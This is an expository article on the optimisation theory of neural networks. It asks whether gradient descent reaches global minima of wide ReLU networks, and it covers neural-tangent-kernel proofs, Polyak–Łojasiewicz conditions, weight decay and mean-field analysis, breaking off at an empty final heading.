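# Whether Gradient Descent Finds the Global Minimum of Wide Neural Networks, Measured Against Convex Solvers

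## What does it mean for training to reach a global minimum?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Almost all training uses gradient descent, which computes how the error responds to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A global minimum is a setting of the weights that gives the lowest error the network can reach on those examples. Because gradient descent only moves toward lower error from where it starts, it may stop at a setting with much higher error than the global minimum.

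Nobody has a general proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, although large networks reach very low errors in practice. Networks with a single hidden layer are useful for studying this question because a convex program gives the exact minimum of their training objective, which can be compared with the value gradient descent reaches.

### The network and its objective

Take n training examples, each consisting of an input x (a list of d numbers) and a target y. A two-layer ReLU network computes

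f(x) = Σ_j α_j max(x·u_j, 0),

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. Neuron j forms a weighted sum of the inputs with its input weights u_j, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This on-off rule is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The output weights α_j then combine the neurons. The number m is the width of the network, and a network is overparameterised if it has enough neurons or weights to fit every training example exactly. Each neuron is on for some examples and off for others, and the list of ones and zeros that records this is its activation pattern.

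The training loss is the sum or average of the errors on the n examples, here mostly the squared difference between f(x) and y. Practitioners usually add weight decay, a penalty of β/2 times the sum of all squared weights, where β > 0 sets the strength. The training loss plus this penalty is the regularised objective. Under plain gradient descent, adding the penalty is equivalent to shrinking every weight by the same small fraction at each training step, which gives weight decay its name. The two procedures differ for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, as Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues point out in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025).

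### Downhill methods, easy problems and hard ones

Let w be all the weights together, L the objective and h the step size. Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − h∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of L with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation and is correct on average. Because this estimate is noisy, SGD with a constant step size ends up hovering around a minimum, as Petersen and Zech explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), and it needs larger batches or shrinking steps to converge. In the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, the smooth curve w′(t) = −∇L(w(t)). Theorists like gradient flow because the objective cannot rise along the curve, whereas a finite step can overshoot.

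A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convex functions have no spurious minima or saddle points, so a downhill method with sensible steps does not get stuck above the lowest value. The training loss is convex in the network's outputs but not in its weights. For one neuron and one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the weights (u, α) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give an output of 1 and a loss of 0, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives an output of 1.56 and a loss of 0.32.

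Roughly, computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. A running time like 2ⁿ is impractical beyond small n. The usual kinds of convex problems have polynomial-time methods. Finding the best weights of a neural network is NP-hard, as Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci note in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), so no polynomial-time method can handle every data set unless P = NP, which few experts expect. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so gradient descent may still succeed on the data people actually have, or on networks much wider than the data require.

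### Where descent can stop

Gradient descent stops at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. These include global minima, spurious local minima, and saddle points. A spurious local minimum is at least as good as all its neighbours but is not global. At a saddle point, the objective falls in some direction. Petersen and Zech consider saddle points less of a problem than spurious local minima because the randomness in SGD can eventually push the weights off them.

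The objective of a ReLU network has kinks where a neuron switches between on and off, and the ordinary gradient may not exist there. The standard substitute is the Clarke gradient, which is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points. A point is stationary if this set contains zero, but a stationary point need not be a minimum. For |x|, the limits at 0 are −1 and +1, which average to zero, so 0 is stationary, and it is the minimum. The function −|x| has the same limits at 0, so 0 is stationary there too, although it is the maximum.

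General convergence results for neural networks concern stationary points. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues proved in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018) that the limit points of SGD are Clarke stationary, including for ReLU networks, as long as the weights stay bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For networks with smooth activations, including transformers, Wang showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point from almost every initialization. Neither theorem establishes whether the stationary point is a global minimum.

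A spurious valley is a region from which every path to a global minimum must raise the objective somewhere along the way, which makes it a larger obstacle than a single bad point. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) made the idea central. An exercise in Petersen and Zech's book suggests how to build one from a single neuron. Take two examples, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = −1 with y = 2, and no weight decay. If u is positive, the neuron is on only for the first example, and fitting it leaves a loss of 4. If u is negative, the neuron can fit the second example instead, which lowers the loss to 1. To go from positive to negative, u must cross zero, where the network outputs 0 and the loss is 5, so any path from a loss of 4 to a loss of 1 must first go up.

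A second neuron removes this valley. Suppose both neurons have positive u and the loss is 4. We can shift the whole output onto one neuron so that the other has α = 0, move the other neuron's u to the negative side without changing the loss, and then raise its α until it fits the second example. The loss never rises along this path and ends at 0. Gradient descent does not follow the path, because the first example is already fitted and both neurons are off for the second, so the gradient is zero. Even when a loss has no spurious valleys, gradient descent may therefore stop at a spurious local minimum.

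### Zero loss and the lowest regularised objective

"Reaching the global minimum" has two meanings, and they call for different evidence.

Without weight decay, a network trained on squared error is at a global minimum if its training loss is zero, because squared error cannot be negative. Anyone can check this by running the network on the training data. The logistic loss, common in classification, never reaches zero and approaches it only as the weights grow without bound. If a network is wide enough to fit the data, a loss that levels off above zero shows that training has not reached a global minimum. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), the loss of a network with 8,000 training examples in five dimensions levelled off at about 0.082. Further training with a shrinking step size lowered it only to slightly above 0.0815, which ruled out too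 large a step as the cause and suggested a spurious stationary point.

The best-known evidence that gradient descent can reach zero training loss comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. An Inception network, an image model with about 1.6 million weights, matched the random labels on 100% of the training images. On new images its accuracy was 9.78%, about the rate of guessing. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons reached 99.34% on the random training labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand classes, training accuracy with random labels was 95.20%.

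The random-label experiment is famous for challenging theories of generalisation (performance on new data), and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses it in that context. For optimisation, it is mainly evidence about reaching zero loss, because Zhang and colleagues ran most of these tests without weight decay or other explicit regularisers. They reported that Inception and the plain multilayer networks still fitted random labels with weight decay on, while AlexNet, an older image model, failed to converge. But the regularised objective depends on the size of the weights as well as on the errors, so perfect accuracy does not show that training minimised it. Smaller weights might have fitted the labels equally well.

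With weight decay, the target is the lowest value of the regularised objective, which nobody knows in advance. It is positive in all but trivial cases and varies with the data, the width and β. If the objective falls to 0.31 and stays there, that may be the minimum, but the curve would look the same if other weights could give 0.25. The weights may also keep moving after the curve flattens. In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) tracked networks whose loss had apparently converged and found the weights still travelling long distances through flat regions.

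Weight decay also makes the set of global minima much smaller. Dividing a neuron's input weights by a positive number and multiplying its output weight by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so without weight decay every global minimum belongs to an infinite family. With weight decay, only the member whose input and output weights have equal norm can be a global minimum. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) describes the whole set of global minima for one-dimensional inputs. For large m, moderate weight decay reduces the set's dimension from 2m − 2 to m − 2 and makes the set bounded, whereas it is unbounded without weight decay.

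Results about training with weight decay can still concern the global minima of the training loss without the penalty. For example, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* that, for a broad class of smooth networks, gradient descent with weight decay enters a neighbourhood of these minima. How close it comes to the lowest value of the regularised objective is a separate question.

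### One example and one neuron

The smallest case with weight decay fits on a page. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci use it as an illustration in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020). There is one training example, x = 1 with y = 1, one neuron, and β = 1:

L(u, α) = (1 − max(u, 0)α)² + ½(u² + α²).

If u ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0, so the squared error is 1 and L is at least 1. If u > 0, write p = uα for the output. Because (u − |α|)² cannot be negative, the penalty ½(u² + α²) is at least |p|, with equality when u = |α|. So L is at least (1 − p)² + |p|. For p < 0 this bound exceeds 1. For p ≥ 0 it equals ¾ + (p − ½)², which is smallest at p = ½. The global minimum is therefore 0.75, at u = α = 1/√2. There the network outputs ½ although the target is 1, because moving the output closer to 1 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the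 squared error.

Now follow gradient flow. While u > 0,

u′ = 2(1 − uα)α − u and α′ = 2(1 − uα)u − α.

Subtracting gives (u² − α²)′ = −2(u² − α²), so if |u| = |α| at the start, |u| and |α| stay equal throughout training. Such a start has |u| = |α| = s for some s > 0, and u and α have one of four combinations of signs.

If u = α = s, the equations reduce to s′ = s(1 − 2s²). The size grows when it is below 1/√2 and shrinks when it is above, so the flow converges to the global minimum from every positive s. If u = s and α = −s, the output has the wrong sign, so the error and the penalty both push the weights towards zero, and s′ = −s(3 + 2s²). If u = −s, the neuron is off for the only example, so the error has zero gradient and the penalty shrinks both weights like e^(−t), whatever the sign of α. The flow therefore ends at (0, 0), where L = 1, for every sign pattern except u = α = s.

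The origin is a saddle point. Along u = α = s the objective is 1 − s² + s⁴, which falls below 1 as soon as s moves away from 0, but the three failing flows approach the origin from other directions and stay there. Their curves flatten at 1 as smoothly as the successful one flattens at 0.75, so we could not identify the failure from a curve without the calculation above. Without weight decay, the same four starts end at a loss of either 0 or 1, which makes success and failure easy to tell apart.

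Unbalanced starts do somewhat better. While u > 0, adding the two equations gives (u + α)′ = (u + α)(1 − 2uα), so the flow reaches the global minimum whenever u and u + α both start positive. Every other start fails, leaving aside the borderline case u = 0. If both weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, the chance of success is 3/8.

Gradient flow is more likely to reach the global minimum when the network is wider. With m neurons the minimum is still 0.75, and if the network's starting output is below 1, gradient flow reaches it as long as at least one neuron has a good start. The probability that no neuron has a good start is (5/8)^m, which is less than 1% for ten neurons. This is an easy case, because there is only one training example.

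The global minimum also depends on the strength of the penalty. In this example, when β is 2 or more, the global minimum is (0, 0), a network that always outputs zero. Eshima and Yamada proved a general version for wide networks whose output scale shrinks with width. They showed that if the penalty shrinks more slowly than the output scale, all-zero weights are the only global minimum. In their experiments in that regime, SGD collapsed to zero and Adam did not, even with the penalty included in the objective. Adam therefore missed the global minimum, though a practitioner would probably prefer its result.

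There are proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss for very wide networks, and Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* outlines one of them for general readers. The full question is for which data, widths, starting weights and objectives, with or without weight decay, gradient descent ends at the global minimum.

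## Can gradient descent be proved to reach zero loss on very wide networks?

Yes, gradient descent can be proved to reach zero training loss if the network is wide enough and training has no weight decay. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent from random starting weights brings the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network to zero with high probability, provided that no two inputs are parallel. The proof is short enough to follow step by step, and it shows where the enormous widths in this literature come from and why the argument fails once training includes weight decay.

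### From weights to errors

Du and colleagues simplified the network slightly by fixing each output weight α_j at +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen with equal probability, and training only the input weights u_j with gradient descent. The input weights start as random draws from a standard normal distribution, and every input vector has length 1. The training loss is L = ½ Σ_i r_i², where r_i = y_i − f(x_i) is the error, or residual, on example i.

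L is not convex in the weights, so Du and colleagues tracked the n residuals instead. Under gradient flow, neuron j moves according to

u_j′ = α_j Σ_k r_k x_k,

where the sum runs over the examples k for which the neuron is on. This movement changes the output on every example for which the neuron is on. Adding up the changes over all neurons, with α_j² = 1/m, gives

r_i′ = −Σ_k H_ik r_k,

where H_ik is x_i·x_k times the share of neurons that are on for both example i and example k.

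The n × n matrix H is a Gram matrix, meaning a table of inner products. Here the inner products are between the gradients of the network's outputs on two examples, and researchers call the function that produces them the neural tangent kernel. The smallest eigenvalue of H, written λ_min(H), is the largest number λ for which r·Hr ≥ λ|r|² holds for every vector r. The squared error therefore satisfies

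(|r|²)′ = −2 r·Hr ≤ −2 λ_min(H) |r|².

The loss shrinks exponentially if λ_min(H) stays above a fixed positive number. If λ_min(H) is zero, some combination of errors may not shrink at all.

H changes during training as neurons switch on and off. At the start of training, the share of neurons that are on for both of two given examples approaches a fixed probability as the width grows, so H approaches a fixed matrix H^∞ that depends only on the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the entry of H^∞ for two inputs at angle θ as cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π).

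The smallest eigenvalue of H^∞ is λ0. For two examples at right angles it is ½, at 60 degrees it is ⅓, and at 10 degrees it is only 0.035, because a network's outputs can hardly differ much on two nearly identical inputs. Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. It is at most ½, the average of the eigenvalues. If the width is at least of order n²/λ0², up to a logarithmic factor, then λ_min(H) is very likely to be at least ¾λ0 at the start of training.

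### Why width keeps the matrix still

A neuron changes its contribution to H only by switching on or off for some example. If it starts with |u_j·x_i| larger than R, it cannot switch on example i without moving farther than R. Since the starting values follow a bell curve, at most a share 0.8R of neurons start closer than that. Du and colleagues concluded that if every neuron stays within

R = cδλ0/n²

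of its start, where c is a small constant and δ is the probability of failure one is willing to accept, then λ_min(H) stays above λ0/2.

The neurons stay that close if there are enough of them. Each output weight has size 1/√m, so a neuron's speed is at most √n |r|/√m. As long as |r| shrinks exponentially, the total distance a neuron travels is at most a constant times √n |r(0)|/(λ0√m). Each neuron moves less in a wider network because the correction to the outputs is spread over more neurons.

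This looks circular, since the errors decay only if the neurons stay close, and the neurons stay close only if the errors decay. A proof by contradiction closes the loop. Suppose some neuron eventually reaches distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Until then H was well behaved, so the errors decayed and the neuron travelled no farther than the bound above. If m is large enough to make that bound smaller than R, the neuron cannot have reached R. The errors therefore decay forever:

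|r(t)|² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) |r(0)|².

### What the bound means for 1,000 examples

Setting the travel bound below R requires m to be at least of order n⁵|r(0)|²/(λ0⁴δ²). The starting error |r(0)|² is at most of order n/δ, so the final condition is

m = Ω(n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)),

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Four of the six powers of n come from squaring the n² in R, one comes from the neurons' speed and one from the starting error.

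For n = 1,000, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Even with the best possible λ0 of ½ and a 10% chance of failure, the other factors raise the required width to 1.6 × 10²² neurons, before multiplying by the constant. R is then below 10⁻⁷, whereas each neuron's weight vector has an initial length of about 32 when the inputs have 1,000 dimensions.

The theorem also covers gradient descent with steps of finite size. The step size η must be at most of order λ0/n², and each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by 1 − ηλ0/2. With n = 1,000 examples, λ0 = ½ and η = λ0/n², halving the bound takes about 5.5 million steps.

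Du and colleagues ran 100 passes of gradient descent on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions with random targets, using networks narrow enough for an ordinary computer. As the proof predicts, wider networks converged faster, a smaller share of their neurons switched between active and inactive, and their weights moved less. They expected sharper probability estimates to reduce the width the proof requires. Training both layers together increases that width by only a logarithmic factor.

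### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Most later proofs keep the core of this one and change how they establish it. The core is an inequality named after the mathematicians Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. For a loss whose lowest value is zero, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is

|∇L|² ≥ μL for some fixed μ > 0.

Wherever |∇L|² ≥ μL for some μ > 0, the gradient can vanish only if the loss is zero, so there are no spurious local minima or saddle points, even if L is not convex. Under gradient flow L′ = −|∇L|², so L falls at least as fast as e^(−μt) while the inequality holds. In the proof above, |∇L|² = r·Hr ≥ λ_min(H)|r|² = 2λ_min(H)L, so μ is twice the smallest eigenvalue of H.

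The one-neuron example from the previous section satisfies the condition in some regions but not in others. Without weight decay, and with the neuron on, the loss is L = (1 − uα)², and |∇L|² = 4(u² + α²)L. The gradient is large compared with the loss away from the origin, but it is zero at the origin, where the loss is 1. The condition therefore holds only in regions that exclude the origin, and a convergence proof must also show that training stays inside such a region.

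Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a simple test for this. Draw a ball of radius r around the starting weights and let μ be the smallest value of |∇L|²/L inside it. If

4L(start) < r²μ,

gradient flow never leaves the ball and converges exponentially to a point with zero loss. The reason is that √L falls by at least ½√μ for every unit of distance the weights travel. The whole path can therefore be no longer than 2√(L(start)/μ), and the test makes this length smaller than r. A similar result holds for gradient descent with small enough steps.

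Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for reaching zero loss. In the one-neuron example with u = α = s, initializations pass only when s is between about 0.82 and 1.41, although gradient flow reaches zero loss from every positive s.

Chatterjee applied the test to networks of any fixed depth and width. The theorem requires linearly independent inputs instead of large width, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. Even one neuron can then fit the data, because a single weight vector u can give every u·x_i any desired value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the theorem could cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images.

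Training also starts from special weights, which are zero in the first layer, positive between hidden layers so that their products cannot cancel, and large in the output layer. The activation function must be smooth and strictly increasing, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of leaky ReLU, a variant whose slope is never zero. In Chatterjee's experiments, this initialization made training much faster than standard random weights did at the same small width. The paper has no theorem for stochastic gradient descent and no guarantee for data with far more examples than dimensions.

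### Deep networks and narrower ones

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the kernel-regime argument to deep ReLU networks. The proof requires the width of every hidden layer to exceed a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between two inputs. Earlier finite-width results needed widths exponential in the depth. Gradient descent and SGD then reach any target loss ε in a number of steps that grows like log(1/ε). The result also holds for convolutional and residual networks.

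The main difficulty is that a small change in an early layer could grow as it passes through later ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed that near the random start it does not grow exponentially, and that few neurons switch on or off. They used this to prove a PL inequality in a ball around the start. They acknowledged that the polynomials in their bounds are large and may not apply in practice, and attributed most of their size to worst-case handling of ReLU's kink. They examined the loss surface along the training path of VGG19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Training often left the ball that the theory covers, but the gradient remained large enough to lower the loss.

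According to Nguyen (2021), *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, the best earlier result for deep ReLU networks with squared error required n⁸ neurons in every hidden layer. Nguyen's proof needs only one wide layer. In a deep network, H is a sum of contributions from the layers, none of which can lower the smallest eigenvalue, so Nguyen could keep only the contribution of the output weights. This is FFᵀ, where F lists the outputs of the last hidden layer on each example. Those outputs change continuously even when a neuron switches, so the proof doesn't need to count switches.

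However, FFᵀ can have a positive smallest eigenvalue only if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. Width n is enough if the output weights start at zero and the other weights start sufficiently large. From a common random start, two-layer networks need width of order n². Deep networks need one layer of about n³ neurons, provided that the input dimension and the widths of the other layers are much smaller than n.

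In *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020), Nguyen and Mondelli had already proved convergence for networks with smooth activations and only one layer of width n. Their argument did not cover ReLU, whose derivative jumps and can be zero. In *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi counted weights instead of neurons. They showed that about n² weights, or n²/d neurons, suffice for two-layer networks with smooth activations. Their requirement for ReLU is somewhat larger. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) proves convergence for widths below n² when both layers are trained.

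A network generally needs about n weights to fit n arbitrary targets, and Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) came close to that minimum in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*. They proved that, for smooth activations and random data, the smallest eigenvalue is safely positive once the last two hidden layers have about n weights between them, so each can have roughly √n neurons. They also proved that gradient descent converges from a suitably chosen start. However, the required number of weights includes a factor of (log n)⁸, which is about 5 million for n = 1,000. With that factor and no other constants, each of the two layers would need about 72,000 neurons instead of 32.

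For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the width required for two-layer ReLU networks to a power of log n, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). Their method uses a scaling property that deep networks lack.

For squared error, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that 4 log(n/δ) neurons are enough for a two-layer ReLU network to reach zero loss under gradient flow. With n = 1,000 examples and a δ = 1% chance of failure, that is 47 neurons. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, and each neuron's output weight must start at least as large in magnitude as the length of its input weight vector. PyTorch's default initialization is very unlikely to meet the second condition.

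An example can be fitted if some neuron is active for it and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability ¼, so p neurons all fail on a given example with probability (¾)^p, and p must grow like log n to cover all n examples. Dana and colleagues showed that with nearly orthogonal inputs, an example that has such a neuron at the start always has one, which gives a PL inequality along the whole training path. For exactly orthogonal inputs, a logarithmic number of neurons is also necessary.

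Near-orthogonality is a strong condition. For n random inputs, Dana and colleagues guarantee it only when the dimension is at least of order n², or about a million for 1,000 examples. For 3,072-dimensional data, the guarantee would cover on the order of √3,072, or about 55, examples.

The table compares these requirements, leaving out unknown constants and, except where stated, logarithms.

| Proof | Network | Neurons in the wide layer | For n = 1,000 |
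|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | two-layer ReLU | n⁶/λ0⁴ | at least 10¹⁹ |
| Nguyen, random start | deep ReLU | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Nguyen, random start | two-layer ReLU | n² | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen, special start | deep ReLU | n | 1,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | two-layer, smooth | n²/d | 1,000 if d = 1,000 |
| Bombari and colleagues, special start | deep, smooth | √n | 32, or 72,000 with the logarithms |
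| Dana and colleagues | two-layer ReLU, nearly orthogonal inputs | 4 log(n/δ) | 47 if δ = 0.01 |

### How far the proofs reach

Zhang and colleagues' network with 512 hidden neurons, described in the previous section, fitted 99.34% of 50,000 random labels. For that many examples, Nguyen's n² bound is 2.5 billion neurons, and even Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for smooth activations is about 800,000. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi noted that popular networks are much less overparameterised than the theory requires and converge faster than it predicts.

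These proofs are also limited to training in which the weights hardly move, known as the kernel regime. The network's output is then almost exactly its starting output plus a linear function of the change in the weights, so training amounts to fitting a linear model whose features, the gradients at the random start, never change. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that the weights gradient descent finds in their setting also solve the corresponding linear problem. The theorems therefore explain why gradient descent succeeds when a network behaves like a linear model, but networks in practice usually learn new features as they train.

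A network can also leave the kernel regime because its step size is too large. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured how far the weights moved and the PL ratio, |∇L|²/L. At width 1,024 and step size 0.001, the weights left the region around their starting point, with a final drift of 1.870, and the PL ratio worsened. Halving the step size reduced the drift to 0.158 and restored the ratio. Their theorem covers only runs that stay in the region, and they present it as a sufficient condition for fast convergence, not a general explanation.

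Results that let the weights move far from their starting values have so far had to give up something else. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) assume only smooth activations and suitably small steps, with no condition on width, depth, data or starting weights. But they show just that the smallest squared gradient norm seen so far tends to zero, so the loss may still level off above zero. Their bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/L) after T steps for a network with L layers, so halving it takes 4 times as many steps with two layers and 1,024 times as many with ten.

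Wang's 2026 theorem, which covers transformers, proves convergence to near a stationary point. It requires one layer wider than n times the data dimension, and it uses a PL-type inequality whose constant μ is positive at every step but may shrink towards zero. The one-neuron example shows why a shrinking constant is not enough to guarantee zero loss. When the weights start at u = s and α = −s, the ratio |∇L|²/L = 4(u² + α²) is positive at every moment, but both weights shrink to zero and the loss ends at 1. Other proofs let neurons move far and still reach a global minimum, but they require infinite width or special data.

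### What changes with weight decay

All the proofs of zero loss above depend on knowing that the minimum loss is zero. With weight decay, the corresponding PL condition compares |∇L|² with the gap between the regularised objective and its minimum, which is unknown.

The kernel-regime argument also fails for a more basic reason. Add the penalty (β/2) Σ_j |u_j|² to Du and colleagues' loss, and consider any stationary point. Scaling all the u_j up or down together cannot change the objective to first order there, which gives

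β Σ_j |u_j|² = Σ_i r_i f(x_i) = Σ_i r_i (y_i − r_i) ≤ ¼ Σ_i y_i².

The total squared length of the neurons at the end of training is therefore at most Σ_i y_i²/(4β), however wide the network is. At the random start it is about md. With 1,000 examples, targets of size at most 1, β = 0.01 and m = d = 1,000, this total must fall from about a million to at most 25,000. The neurons must lose most of their length, whereas the proof of zero loss allowed each one to move less than 10⁻⁷.

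In September 2026, Wang and colleagues directly analysed gradient descent with weight decay for networks with smooth activations. They proved that, with a small enough fixed step size η, the regularised objective keeps falling while the weights are outside a small ball around zero. This decrease could come entirely from the penalty, so they added an assumption to control the training loss. They assumed that, within the region training can reach, part of the set of zero-loss weights separates the starting weights from the small ball. Because each step is short, the weights must come within a distance of order η of this part of the set on their way to the ball. The training loss is then of order η² from some step K₁ to a later step K₂.

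The one-neuron example has such a wall, the curve uα = 1. With β = 1 and a start at u = α = 2, gradient flow moves towards the origin and crosses the curve at u = α = 1, where the training loss is zero and the regularised objective is 1. The flow then continues to u = α = 1/√2, where the training loss has risen to ¼ and the objective has reached its minimum of 0.75. The theorem describes only the crossing. K₂ must be finite whenever the minimum of the regularised objective is positive, because the theorem guarantees that the objective shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step up to step K₂, and it cannot do so forever without falling below that minimum.

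The assumption that the wall exists is also much stronger than the example suggests. Each target number imposes one equation on the weights, so with p weights and k target numbers the zero-loss set normally has p − k dimensions. Only a set with at least p − 1 dimensions can divide a p-dimensional ball, as a curve can divide a disc but not a solid ball. With two or more target numbers, the assumption therefore fails for almost every choice of targets. In the exceptional cases where the wall exists, the theorem proves that training passes near the minimisers of the unpenalised loss. It does not bound the distance to the lowest regularised objective.

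Reaching the global minimum of the regularised objective can take far more neurons than reaching zero training loss. For n orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues need only about log n neurons to reach zero training loss. Boursier and colleagues proved that, on a particular dataset of n orthogonal inputs, gradient flow with weight decay misses the global minimum of the regularised objective with high probability unless the width is of order 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰¹ neurons for 1,000 examples.

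## What can be proved when the neurons move far from their starting weights?

If gradient flow on an infinitely wide two-layer network converges, and the starting neurons point in every direction, then it converges to a global minimum. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved this in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* without limiting how far the neurons move. Their theorem allows a penalty on the weights, but it does not give the width or training time needed. Proofs for finite networks outside the kernel regime give both, but only for special data and usually for special starting weights.

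### The network as a distribution over neurons

In Du and colleagues' proof the output weights had size 1/√m, so a very wide network could change its outputs a lot while each neuron barely moved. Suppose instead that the output is an average over the neurons:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j α_j max(x·u_j, 0).

Each neuron now adds a term of order 1/m, so the output changes only if many neurons move a distance that does not shrink as m grows. If we multiply all the original network's weights by √m and average its neurons instead of summing them, the outputs stay the same. The weight-decay penalty also stays the same if we average it over the neurons.

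The order of the neurons does not matter, so we can describe the network by a distribution μ, the share of neurons at each setting of (u, α). The output f(x) is the average of α max(x·u, 0) over μ. With infinitely many neurons, μ can be smooth, like a bell curve. Physicists call a system "mean field" when each particle responds only to the average effect of all the others. This is also true of neurons, because a neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through the network's outputs.

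Mixing two distributions half and half averages the outputs of the two networks. The training loss is convex in the outputs and the averaged penalty is linear in μ, so the regularised objective is convex in μ.

The loss is still not convex in the weights, because mixing two distributions is different from averaging two sets of weights. In the first section, averaging the weights of the neurons (2, ½) and (½, 2) raised the loss from 0 to 0.32, whereas a network with half its neurons at each setting still has zero loss. Convexity in μ does not by itself show that training reaches the minimum, because gradient descent moves neurons continuously and cannot transfer a share of them directly to a better place.

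### Why a spread-out network cannot settle at a bad point

Let r_k = y_k − f(x_k) be the error on example k, let the training loss be the sum of the squared errors, and define

h(u, α) = −2α Σ_k r_k max(x_k·u, 0) + (β/2)(|u|² + α²).

Adding a small share ε of neurons at (u, α) changes the objective by about εh(u, α). Under gradient flow, each neuron moves with velocity −∇h, once we speed up time by a factor of m to cancel the 1/m in the average. The function h also changes during training because the errors r_k change. Chizat and Bach treat the movement of μ as a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent when we measure the distance between two distributions by how far the neurons must travel to turn one into the other.

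The flow stops when ∇h is zero at every neuron. At a global minimum, h must also be nonnegative everywhere, including at weights that no neuron has. The flow can therefore stop before reaching a global minimum, as it can with the two examples from the first section, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = −1 with y = 2. If every neuron has positive u and the network fits the first example, the errors are 0 and 2, and without weight decay h = −4α max(−u, 0). Both h and its gradient are zero wherever u is positive, so the flow stops at a loss of 4. But h is negative where u < 0 and α > 0. If the network had a neuron there with |u| = α, both weights would start to grow like e^(4t) and the loss would fall.

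Chizat and Bach prove that a spread-out start always supplies such neurons. Suppose μ converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum, so that the limiting surface h is negative at some point. Multiplying both u and α by any c > 0 multiplies h by c² (2-homogeneity), so h is negative along the whole ray from the origin through that point. For some small η > 0, the rays on which h is at most −η at distance 1 from the origin form a cone.

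As μ converges, the surface converges too. After some time, h is at most −η/2 at distance 1 from the origin throughout the cone, and it slopes down into the cone everywhere along the boundary, so a neuron inside cannot leave. At distance s from the origin, such a neuron moves outward at a speed of at least ηs, so its distance grows at least as fast as e^(ηt). If a positive share of the neurons is in the cone, the neurons' average squared distance from the origin grows without bound, and μ cannot converge.

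The proof also requires that the cone contain neurons at that late time. Chizat and Bach start with neurons covering a whole sphere around the origin, or a similar closed surface. Gradient flow can stretch and fold this surface but cannot tear it in finite time. No part of it can reach the origin in finite time either, because a neuron's speed is at most a constant times its distance from the origin. Every ray from the origin therefore still crosses the surface at any finite time, so the cone contains a positive share of the neurons, which completes the contradiction.

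### What the theorem leaves open

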